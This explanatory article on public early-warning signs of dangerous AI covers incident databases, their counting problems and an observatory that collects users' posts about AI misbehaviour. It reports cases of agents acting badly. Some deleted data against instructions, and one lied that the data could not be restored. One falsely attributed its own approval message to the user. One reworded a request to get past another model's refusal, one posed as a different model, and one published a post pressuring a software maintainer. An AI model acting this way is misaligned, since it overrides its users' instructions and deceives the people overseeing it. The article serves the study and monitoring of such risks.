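# Public warning signs of dangerous AI that outsiders can observe

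## What a public warning indicator is and how to judge one

Public warning signs of dangerous AI are signs of growing danger from advanced AI that people outside the AI companies can observe. They include news reports of accidents, conversations users post online, securities filings, data centre building sites, job advertisements, and independent researchers' test results for released models.

The practice of watching for such signs comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts developed "indications and warning" methods to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and equipment buildups. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly applied these methods to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The methods do not transfer perfectly. When analysts discover a new group of state-backed hackers, they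 can guess its aims from its sponsor, budget and political setting. One open-source investigator, interviewed by Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), compared a runaway AI system to an alien invasion, because analysts have no past cases to help them guess what it would do. Bollinger and colleagues think the comparison fits less well when the system works inside a ministry or a bank, where investigators can find out what its instructions were, what it had access to and whom it served.

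### The dangers in question

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which people use AI to break into computer systems or develop biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, reported that malicious actors and state-associated groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In both cases, much of the evidence came from AI companies themselves.

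Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. The concern is mainly about agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Bollinger and colleagues describe two routes to it. In the first, an agent might escape the computers it runs on and acquire money or computing power. They judged that this required abilities that AI systems had not fully shown by June 2026. In the second, an agent with a legitimate job might gradually go beyond its assigned role while its operators read its output less and less critically and hand over decisions they never meant to give away. This second route requires no new abilities and would produce no dramatic event for reporters to notice.

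The last danger is AI research automation, in which AI systems do the work of developing AI systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe the risk as an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers can produce code and experiments faster than people can review them, and staff who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Automation could also shrink the gap, because AI systems leave extensive logs and can help with the checking. Faster research could add to the other dangers by producing abilities useful in weapons or attacks before defences are ready.

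### Where the evidence sits

A few companies hold most of the information an observer would want. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers leave much undisclosed about their training data, the safety problems that arose and the results of their own tests. The leading companies also use internal models more capable than anything the public can try. Outsiders cannot easily build their own copy to study, because training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

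Some harm could happen entirely inside an AI company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) deals with models that act harmfully while their own developer is using them, for example by sabotaging research or copying out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for research automation, but name only two as feasible starting points for outside groups using public sources: the number of AI researchers a company employs, and how it divides its compute (the computing power used to train and run models) among activities. Only the company can count how often an AI system has tried to subvert an experiment.

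Three intermediaries between AI companies and the public come up throughout this subject. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government research body that studies the risks of advanced AI and tests models. Epoch AI, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an independent research organisation, collects data on AI models and what they cost to train. METR and the institute depend partly on the companies' cooperation. METR has received model access from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute as working with developers to strengthen their safeguards. That access, which they could lose, lets them see more than a journalist can.

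Bollinger and colleagues listed 12 observable traces of AI systems acting outside human control and rated each for feasibility and value. They rated five as highly feasible to watch for, but only two of those as highly valuable: transcripts in which users catch a system misbehaving, and output that goes far beyond what the task required. Evidence that a system was copying itself across computers would also be highly valuable, but they rated its feasibility as low unless regulators open up private network data.

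### Indicators, indications and evaluations

An indicator is something observable that would point to rising danger. An indication is documented evidence that the indicator has appeared. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who build a scale of warning levels on this distinction, list deception of human operators as an indicator. One indication of it came in 2025, when an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that nobody could restore the data. This was also an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside what it was permitted to do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count laboratory experiments as indications, so an indication need not involve harm to anyone. Several of those experiments concern scheming,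 in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend.

A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. Scores on tests of AI research skills are leading because they rise before a company can hand its research over to machines. However, Chan and colleagues point out that a rising score can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far off it still is. A reported outage is lagging. According to Bollinger and colleagues, in December 2025 an agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour interruption. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on which danger is being considered. News of that outage came too late for the customers it affected, but it could still serve as early warning of a larger failure involving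 a more capable agent.

An internal evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour run by its developer, or by an outside party the developer has given access. For example, a developer might check before release whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Shevlane (2023) described Google DeepMind's approach, which was to test whether a model has dangerous abilities and then how prone it is to use them harmfully. Developers can run these tests during training, so they can come earlier than any public sign, but Shevlane acknowledged that they could miss some risks.

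### Six questions to put to a signal

Lead time is the time between a signal becoming visible and the danger it warns of. The lead time needed depends on who has to act. An operator can disconnect an agent in minutes, but Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years. Three months' warning would therefore help a security team but be of little use to a parliament that has not begun drafting a law.

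Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that a signal picks up. The false alarm rate is how often the signal appears when the danger is absent. For instance, investigators who hunt for AI-run accounts sometimes look for people with no other history online. Bollinger and colleagues warn that this test also catches humans who value their privacy, and that an agent with an invented history would escape it. The first error raises the false alarm rate, and the second lowers sensitivity.

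An example with invented numbers shows how the two rates interact. Suppose outsiders watch 110 new models, of which 10 are dangerous and 100 are harmless. A loose signal goes off whenever a user posts something alarming, while a strict signal goes off only after two independent confirmations.

| Signal (invented numbers) | Alarms among 10 dangerous models | Alarms among 100 harmless models | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
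|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9 | 30 | 90% | 30% | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| Strict | 4 | 2 | 40% | 2% | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The loose signal misses almost no dangerous models, but three in four of its alarms are false. The strict signal is usually right when it goes off, but it misses six in ten dangerous models. Which is better depends on the response to an alarm. The loose signal is good enough if the only response is a letter asking the company for an explanation, but some people will want the strict one if an alarm halts a release.

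When dangerous models are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If the 10 dangerous models were among 1,000 harmless ones and both rates stayed the same, the loose signal would produce 309 alarms, of which 9, or about 3%, would be real. Even the strict signal would be right in only 4 of its 24 alarms. In general, if a share *p* of models is dangerous, and the signal has sensitivity *s* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For the gravest dangers *p* is presumably small, so most alarms can be false even when the signal looks accurate.

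Nobody can yet fill in such a table for loss of control with real figures. Bollinger and colleagues based their ratings on interviews and published research, and in June 2026 they knew of no confirmed case to check them against. Someone also has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm, since a lower one catches more real dangers but produces more false alarms. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at measures of research automation and oversight from two companies, one of them Anthropic, and found that neither had proposed a level at which its figures would trigger limits.

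The denominator of an incident rate is the amount of AI use or testing in which the incidents occurred. If reports of misbehaving agents double in a year while the use of agents triples, each use is a third less likely to produce a report. The raw count still matters to the people harmed, but it cannot show whether the systems are getting worse. Companies hold most of the usage figures needed to find out.

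Coverage means the range of systems, places and uses in which a signal could appear. A method may be very sensitive to problems among English-speaking users of popular chatbots but unable to detect problems in a military system or a model running on a private server. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that failures in poor or conflict-affected countries may go unnoticed for long periods because few people there have the means to test and audit AI systems. An absence of reports from these countries is therefore weak evidence of safety.

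The last question is who could distort the signal, and how easily. A company can announce a data centre just by issuing a press release. A finished building or a statement in a securities filing is a costly signal, meaning evidence that is expensive or legally risky to fake. AI systems could also distort the signal. Investigators spotted one agent because it worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no human could do. An expert told Bollinger and colleagues that future agents could keep office hours and simulate lunch breaks, so that clue is easy to remove.

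### Four forms of distortion

The simplest way for a company to distort a public indicator is to withhold results. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong test results, which help with marketing and recruiting, and think companies could withhold weak ones or publish them selectively. Companies might also withhold strong results, because proof that AI systems outperform researchers could alarm the public about jobs or runaway development. But companies also have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and security, and outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding results for those reasons or for self-serving ones.

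Exaggeration, by contrast, raises the false alarm rate. Dramatic stories about an AI system, including stories that it has "gone rogue", can make a product look powerful to customers and investors. One expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed cited a social network marketed as purely for AI agents, where later analysis suggested that humans ran or directed a significant proportion of the accounts. The same suspicion should extend to safety publications, because even a fully accurate transparency report may be part of how a company competes with its rivals.

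A warning sign can also fade while the danger stays the same or grows, because activity has moved out of view, intentionally or not. An agent that runs on a cloud service leaves traces with several firms, but one that runs on its owner's machine leaves far fewer. Companies may relocate to countries with looser rules. Technical change can have the same effect. Some rules identify models by the compute used to train them, but Bengio and colleagues observe that developers can now make a model more capable by using more compute when it answers. Doing so doesn't raise the training figure.

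Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target, because they can improve the measure without improving what it measures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give an example from AI training, although they do not name the law. A developer trains a chatbot to earn high satisfaction scores from users. The chatbot learns to agree with everyone, so the scores rise, but it stops correcting dangerous mistakes. Public signals can fail in the same way. If a developer trains a model on the questions in a safety test, or lets them leak into the training data, the model's score will improve but the model may be no safer. If regulators began to judge companies by their number of reported incidents, a company could improve its record by defining "incident" more narrowly. Every published figure would still be true, which makes this harder to catch than withholding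 or exaggeration.

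## Incident databases built from news reports

Two public collections turn news stories about AI into records that people can count. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, where human editors write the entries. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, where language models sort the news automatically. Both show rising numbers, but whether that means AI is becoming more dangerous depends on how events get into each collection.

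### How a court filing became incident 1558

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors. The motion is now incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database. Anyone can propose an event for the database by submitting a news article, court document or other public source through a web form, and its organisers ask people to submit when in doubt. An editor then checks whether the event already has an entry. A second article about the motion, or one about a later penalty for the firm, would go into the existing entry as another "report" and would not increase the number of incidents.

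Daniel Atherton, the AI Incident Database's lead editor, and Sean McGregor, its executive director, set out the rules for new entries in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). They define an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true, but they need a specific event, an identifiable AI system and at least one source that supports the essential facts. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Each accepted event gets a number, a cautiously worded title, a short description, and labels for who built the system, who used it and who was harmed.

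"Near harm" means that something outside the system prevented the damage. An event counts if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Editors classify dangers that have not yet led to an event separately, as "issues". An example is a research paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack. Editors also normally leave out errors that occur only in testing. This is a serious gap for anyone watching for loss of control, because much of the early evidence of scheming comes from laboratory experiments.

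### How the OECD's software reads the news

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software turns news stories into database entries. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into one "event". The OECD's software retrieves the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, filters out those that look unrelated to harm, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article individually, and the event takes the most common label. Another OpenAI model writes a summary and checks whether the event matches any of the ten most similar existing entries. The software runs daily on events from the previous one to four days. The OECD does not verify the news stories, and its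 description includes no human check of individual entries.

The OECD counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. These are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms.

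The hazard label can cover reports that don't describe anything an AI system did. In September 2026 the hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included an appeal by the UN's human rights chief for regulation, and a television interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI agents could take over the internet within a year. The two collections also define incidents differently. The OECD's software logged an incident when researchers showed that AI tools could exploit a flaw in the US state of Georgia's voting equipment and match voters to their ballots. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules this would probably be an issue rather than an incident, because the researchers were demonstrating a weakness.

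### What the counts contain

The AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026, compared with 101, 108 and 109 in the three previous quarters. Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 by theme in *AI Incident Roundup*. Scams and impersonation were the largest group, with 27 entries, followed by political influence operations with 25. Another 19 involved errors in court filings, policy documents and journalism, and 18 involved machines in the physical world, such as robotaxis. Agents and cybersecurity together accounted for 11.

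A Cybernews analysis, reported by the technology news site TechRound, found 346 incidents in the database for all of 2025. Deepfakes (fake audio, video or images) were involved in 179 of them (52%), and fraud in 132. Both were involved in 107, so about 59% of the incidents involved at least one of the two. Only 37 concerned violent or unsafe content, which Cybernews considered the most severe category.

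These totals are easy to misread because an incident can be added years after it happened. The editors date each incident by when the harm happened if they can, so the Sullivan & Cromwell entry has the date of the filing. According to the dates on Atherton's list, only 56 of the 148 new entries describe events from May, June or July 2026. Another 35 describe events from earlier in 2026, 53 describe events from previous years, and four have no date.

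Atherton also explains that one cluster came from his own research. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, he searched local coverage and worked backwards in time. Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and they make up more than half of the political group. The batch was only 39 entries larger than the previous one, so one editor's research can explain a good part of a quarterly rise.

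Sorting incidents by the date of the event removes this problem, but it makes the most recent months seem to have had fewer incidents than they did, because editors have yet to add many of them. The May to July batch alone contained 41 events from 2025, which had ended months earlier.

The OECD's numbers are much larger. In mid-September 2026, one page of its monitor gave a total of about 17,629 incidents and hazards, while another OECD page gave about 17,048. The OECD is also reclassifying older entries with its current method, so the total can change when nothing new has happened. Entries are dated by news coverage. One entry from 14 September 2026 counts Iowa's plan for spending a legal settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers as an incident. In the AI Incident Database, that plan would be a later development in an older case.

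The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes grew as a share of the coverage, some came and went, and others shrank. A theme's share can shrink even when its number of reports rises. For example, if privacy stories went from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 300, their share would fall from 20% to 10%.

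### The missing denominator

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) names three trends that the OECD's monthly count mixes together: media attention, the spread of AI systems, and how often each use causes harm. Their relationship is roughly a multiplication:

reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that reach the news

The number of reported incidents can double whether harm per use of AI rises or falls. If use grew by half and journalists covered the same share of harms, harm per use rose by a third. If use doubled and journalists became twice as likely to report a harm, harm per use halved.

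Aviation safety experts can avoid this problem because they know how far people fly. The AI Incident Database's founders point out that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No comparable public figure exists for AI use, so the OECD divides the number of incidents by the number of AI-related events in the news. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all AI events was stable. By September, it reported on its website that the share had fallen.

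This finding weakens the common reading that the rising count means AI is becoming more harmful. If newspapers write twice as much about AI, stories about harm will tend to double too, and dividing by all AI news removes much of that effect. But a stable share does not show that AI use has stayed equally safe. A wave of articles about AI investment would lower the share without making any system safer. If AI news grew faster than AI use, harm per use could have risen while the share stayed flat. The size of the share is also uncertain, because the OECD's methodology page gives the average number of new entries as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, which is either 1% or 3% of 1,000 events.

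| Series | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, by date of entry | What the editors have recently found and processed | Whether harm became more common in that period |
| AI Incident Database, by date of event | Which kinds of harm people reported, including early cases of new kinds | The latest trend, or the rate of harm |
| OECD count | How much harm and worry about AI reaches the news, within days | The number of separate events |
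| OECD share of AI news | Whether harm takes up more of the coverage of AI | How often using AI leads to harm |

### Which events get in

News editors prefer stories that are new, emotional and about people. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that this makes news-based databases a poor way to find scheming, since most current cases are technical and cause no deaths. For example, when an agent hides a failed test from its user, a reporter has no victim to interview. Entries can also take weeks or months to appear. The Loss of Control Observatory tries to fill this gap by collecting users' public posts.

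Newsworthiness also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, but individual incidents attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. A local paper may report the first voice-cloning scam in its town but probably not the fiftieth. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect. If so, the number of reported incidents could stay flat while the number of actual incidents grows.

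Atherton and McGregor expect English-language stories, rich countries and prominent companies to be over-represented, and harms inside private organisations to be under-represented. In early 2026 Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and found scams from as far back as 2023 that the database had missed, including one that used the likeness of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. Such searches depend on very few people. The database's website lists only two incident editors, and it lists 902 new incidents under Atherton's name and 93 under the next named contributor's.

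Separate events are hard to count. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. Duplicates can arise sooner. On 12 September 2026, the monitor gained two entries about Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling for slower AI development. Human editors have difficulty deciding what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. An editor could record one incident or one for every family, and nobody knows exactly when the harm began or ended.

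Comparisons between companies are especially weak. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. For example, a victim of a deepfake advertisement can name the social network that showed it but usually doesn't know which tool made it.

### Attempts to correct the numbers

A raw count gives every incident the same weight. In the May to July batch, a scam using a fake picture of a missing puppy counts as one entry, as does a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented a tool that uses a language model to classify the incidents. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) now applies this approach to the database, rating each incident's severity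 for ten types of harm.

*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT, 2026) reports that two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models then matched the experts' agreed ratings at least as closely as the experts had matched each other. This is encouraging for automated rating, but the experts' low agreement made the standard easy to meet. The tracker can probably distinguish a puppy scam from the bombing of a school, but a small rise in average severity could be noise. Ten incidents are also too few to test how well it rates the rare, extreme cases that matter most here.

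*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows methods from disease surveillance, where doctors also report cases late and nobody knows exactly how many people a pathogen has reached. It compares incident counts with rough measures of how much people use a technology. It also uses "nowcasting", which estimates from past delays how many recent events have yet to be reported. For example, if 40% of a quarter's incidents usually enter the database by the end of that quarter, the 56 recorded for May to July 2026 would imply about 140 in total. This works only if the delays stay similar, and a special search like the one in Kosovo changes them. The paper also uses statistical models to estimate which phase a type of incident is in, such as emergence, acceleration or stabilisation.

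Abraham and colleagues could check their results for self-driving cars, because companies in California must report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. They compared the phases they had inferred from the AI Incident Database with these mandatory reports. Agreement was 0.062, again on a scale where 0 is chance. Experts who read the same data found turning points that the statistics had missed. The low agreement is the strongest evidence against reading trends directly from news-based counts. Robotaxi accidents happen on public streets and attract many reporters, so there is little reason to expect a better result for AI misbehaviour inside companies. Abraham and colleagues say that their analysis describes patterns of reporting, not true rates of harm.

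### Whether fraud says anything about catastrophe

Voice-cloning scams have little in common with an AI system escaping its operators. A tenfold rise in these scams might show only that more criminals had discovered a cheap tool, and it could not be used to estimate the chance of an escape. Most of the incidents counted therefore have no direct bearing on loss of control.

These databases are more informative about misuse. Fraud has the most public cases of any form of misuse, and those cases show how quickly criminals adopt a new ability and how well safeguards hold. According to Booth, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often cited before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined, as the technology became better and easier to get. Mylius told Booth that he expected many more cyberattacks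 with large financial losses in the near future. The spread of deepfakes gives little reason to expect a long delay before criminals use a model that can hack. It is a weaker guide to biological weapons, which also require materials and laboratory skill.

The 19 entries about faulty documents may be more revealing than the scams, because Bollinger and colleagues' gradual route to loss of control begins when people stop reading AI output critically. British prosecutors reportedly cited nonexistent cases in two extradition appeals, and an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents. The harm in these entries was usually modest, but professionals whose job was to check the text apparently failed to do so. Nobody knows how many documents they checked properly, so nobody can tell from these entries whether such carelessness is spreading.

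A few entries concern loss of control directly. In February 2026 an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite commands to stop, and in July OpenAI models reportedly broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Although the total number of entries increased, the number on agents and cybersecurity went from 12 between February and April to 11 between May and July. Atherton notes that several important agent cases from late July missed the cutoff. A reader would still have learned more about this danger from the Hugging Face entry than from the total, so the database is more useful as an archive of possible warning signs than as a measure of the overall danger.

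### How someone could move the count

A company can lower the count by not disclosing failures. In a June 2026 note for the AI Incident Database, McGregor argued that product liability law may discourage companies from collecting incidents. Many keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't called incidents. A failure recorded only in those files reaches neither collection unless a customer, court, regulator or journalist makes it public. Companies can also lower the count by disputing that AI was responsible. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to reclassify or remove an entry if the evidence of AI involvement no longer holds up. That rule keeps the record accurate, but it also gives a company a reason to blame an employee instead of the AI.

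Raising the count in the AI Incident Database takes more work. If a campaign group submitted hundreds of articles about a rival or a disliked company, the editors would attach repeated stories to existing entries. But the group could raise the count by searching for real cases the editors had overlooked. Every new entry would be legitimate, and the group could then present the increase as a rise in harm.

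The OECD's count is easier to inflate because nobody has to submit anything. A public warning can count as a hazard if enough news outlets cover it, so AI executives can add to the total by giving interviews and campaigners by publishing open letters. Leaving hazards out of the count would remove most of this effect.

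## Counting AI misbehaviour from users' public posts

When an AI agent deletes files that its user told it to leave alone, the user sometimes posts a screenshot to complain or to ask whether others have had the same problem. The Loss of Control Observatory collects such posts from X (formerly Twitter). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute.

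The method is a form of open-source intelligence, which means gathering and analysing public information for decision-makers. It needs no cooperation from AI companies, and a post can appear minutes after the event. The Centre's researchers describe the method and its first results in *Scheming in the wild*. One of them is Simon Mylius, whose classification approach MIT's incident tracker uses.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

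The researchers wanted transcripts, records of what a user and an AI system wrote to each other. They accepted screenshots and the public links that chatbot companies provide for sharing conversations. They consider the links impossible to doctor, but only screenshots can show coding agents at work outside a chat window.

The search collected posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a chat link, and contained a word that suggested misbehaviour or alarm. It used more than 1,000 terms, from "sandbagging" and "without permission" to "yikes" and the skull emoji, and found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model then removed the clearly irrelevant ones, with instructions to keep a post when in doubt. That left 183,420 posts, about 5% of the total.

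Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read each remaining post and its images and scored the strength and credibility of the evidence of scheming or related behaviour from 0 to 9. The instructions at this stage favoured caution. The model had to choose the lower score when two seemed plausible, assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and give 0 to any post without a transcript. It also had to mark down jokes, complaints about political bias and cases where the user had deliberately provoked the behaviour. Only 895 posts, about one in 205, scored 5 or more.

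Many of the 895 posts described the same events. For example, 112 were about an agent that tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers checked every group of three or more posts by hand and ended up with 698 incidents.

| Score | What the post must show | Incidents |
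|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence that scheming or related behaviour is likelier than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both disobedient and concealed | 1 |
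| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and concealed misbehaviour | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents only just reached the threshold. If the researchers had set it at 6, they would have reported 182 incidents instead of 698.

The manual check fixed some mistakes and introduced others. The software had merged six unrelated cases of Claude deleting users' data, and the researchers separated them. But they also split five posts about the coding tool Replit into separate incidents, although they described two of the posts as later reports of events already on the list and a third as a round-up of several agents' failures. One of those events, the deletion of a company's live database, appears to be the case that made the news in July 2025, before the study period began. A few extra entries hardly matter in a total of 698, but nobody checked the pairs of posts that the software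 had merged.

### Checking the model's scores

Two experts scored 52 posts with the same rules. Their agreement was 0.70, again on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), with large disagreements counting more than small ones. The researchers then had nine language models score the same posts three times each and compared the results with the human consensus, usually the average of the two experts' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the consensus, at 0.77.

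If the measure behaves like an ordinary correlation, the model did about as well as another expert would have, not better. An average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's alone, so it is easier to agree with. Under that assumption, a third expert as good as the first two would score about 0.70 / √((1 + 0.70) / 2), or 0.76, against their average. The result is still useful because 183,420 posts are too many for an expert to read.

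A bigger problem is that few posts describe such behaviour. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour as well as irrelevant posts, but in the full collection fewer than one post in 200 reached the threshold. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to just 0.2% of the posts that didn't deserve it, about 365 of the 895 reports would be false, or four in ten. A test on 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low. To estimate how many of the 895 are false, the experts would have to score a random sample of them without seeing the model's scores.

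### What users caught

The incident that scored 8 took place in February 2026. An agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The researchers gave the incident such a high score because the agent took several steps towards its goal, tried to pressure someone into giving up control over important software, and went beyond what its owner had asked for. The case is unusually well documented because Shambaugh wrote his own account and the owner published the agent's standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this.

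Even so, the attack on Shambaugh wasn't scheming in the strict sense, because the agent made it in public. The researchers call all 698 incidents "scheming-related", a category that includes open disobedience and also concealment without disobedience. They therefore found fewer than 698 cases of an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals.

Some incidents did involve both. In one, Claude wrote a message approving the launch of a website, launched the site, deleted files in the process, and then said the user had written the message. In another, Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video for a coding agent, and the agent reworded the request to say that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments. In a third, a user asked an agent running on Kimi, a Chinese model, to start Claude Opus, and the agent failed to do so and posed as Opus for seven hours.

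Most of the harm was small or reversible, but there were exceptions. When someone asked an agent that managed a cryptocurrency fund for a small payment, it sent tokens worth about $270,000. A Google coding tool, asked to clear a cache, wiped a drive that held years of photographs.

These cases are strongest as proof that certain behaviours happen at all. Critics of laboratory research on scheming object that the experiments are artificial and can push a model into playing a villain. A well-documented case from ordinary work answers that objection for the behaviour in question, no matter how many other users had no trouble. The researchers found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test, which they attributed to looking outside test settings. They did find that Gemini sometimes treated a real conversation as a test and adjusted its answers accordingly.

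### The fivefold rise

The researchers' main result is a 4.9-fold rise in incidents, from 65 in the first 32 days of the study to 319 in the last 32 days. A rise this large is very unlikely to be chance. To test whether people were simply talking more about AI, the researchers compared it with two other counts from X. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479.

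These comparisons show that general chatter accounts for only part of the rise. In the researchers' statistical model, incidents grew by about 47% a month, or about 27% after adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post. Neither baseline measures how much people used agents. A person who starts using a coding agent every day has many more chances to see one misbehave, but may not complain more about AI in general.

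Agents were spreading quickly during those five months. OpenClaw, free software for running a personal AI agent, appears in several of the most striking incidents. It came out in November 2025, so hardly anyone could have posted about it in the first period. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. That figure shows the scale of use but not how fast it grew, so the effect of that growth on the incident rate can only be estimated with assumed numbers.

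Suppose that people who post on X gave agents one million tasks in the first period, so that the 65 incidents amounted to 65 per million tasks. If use doubled by the last period, 319 incidents in two million tasks would be about 160 per million, or 2.5 times the earlier rate. If use grew tenfold, the rate would be about 32 per million, or half the earlier rate. Changes in posting habits affect the estimate in the same way. If use grew by a factor of *g* and the likelihood that a user posts about an incident grew by a factor of *r*, the rate per task changed by a factor of 4.9 / (*g* × *r*).

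| Assumed growth in agent use | Rate per task if users were as likely to post as before | Rate per task if users were 1.5 times as likely to post |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 times as high | 1.6 times as high |
| 4.9-fold | unchanged | 0.7 times as high |
| 10-fold | 0.5 times as high | 0.3 times as high |

The researchers acknowledge that wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave could each explain the rise, and that their method cannot separate these causes. The rise is therefore not evidence that the models became less obedient.

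### Was July 2026 a record?

The observatory kept counting after the study ended. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Centre's 28 August publication, gives the most detailed account of the later figures. It reports 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, an increase of 94%. English-language coverage, including The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), presented the July figure as a record.

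The record in Sina's report is for the 30 days to 7 August, when the observatory logged 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March. July as a calendar month set no record, since it averaged 9.9 incidents a day. The study had already counted 319 incidents in February and March, and its last 32 days averaged 10.0 a day.

The apparent contradiction therefore comes from comparing different periods. A change of method isn't needed to explain it, and none of the news reports mentions one. A small change could still have affected the count, for example if the observatory had switched to a newer scoring model or added new AI product names to its search. Rescoring the March posts with the current settings would show whether the two peaks are comparable.

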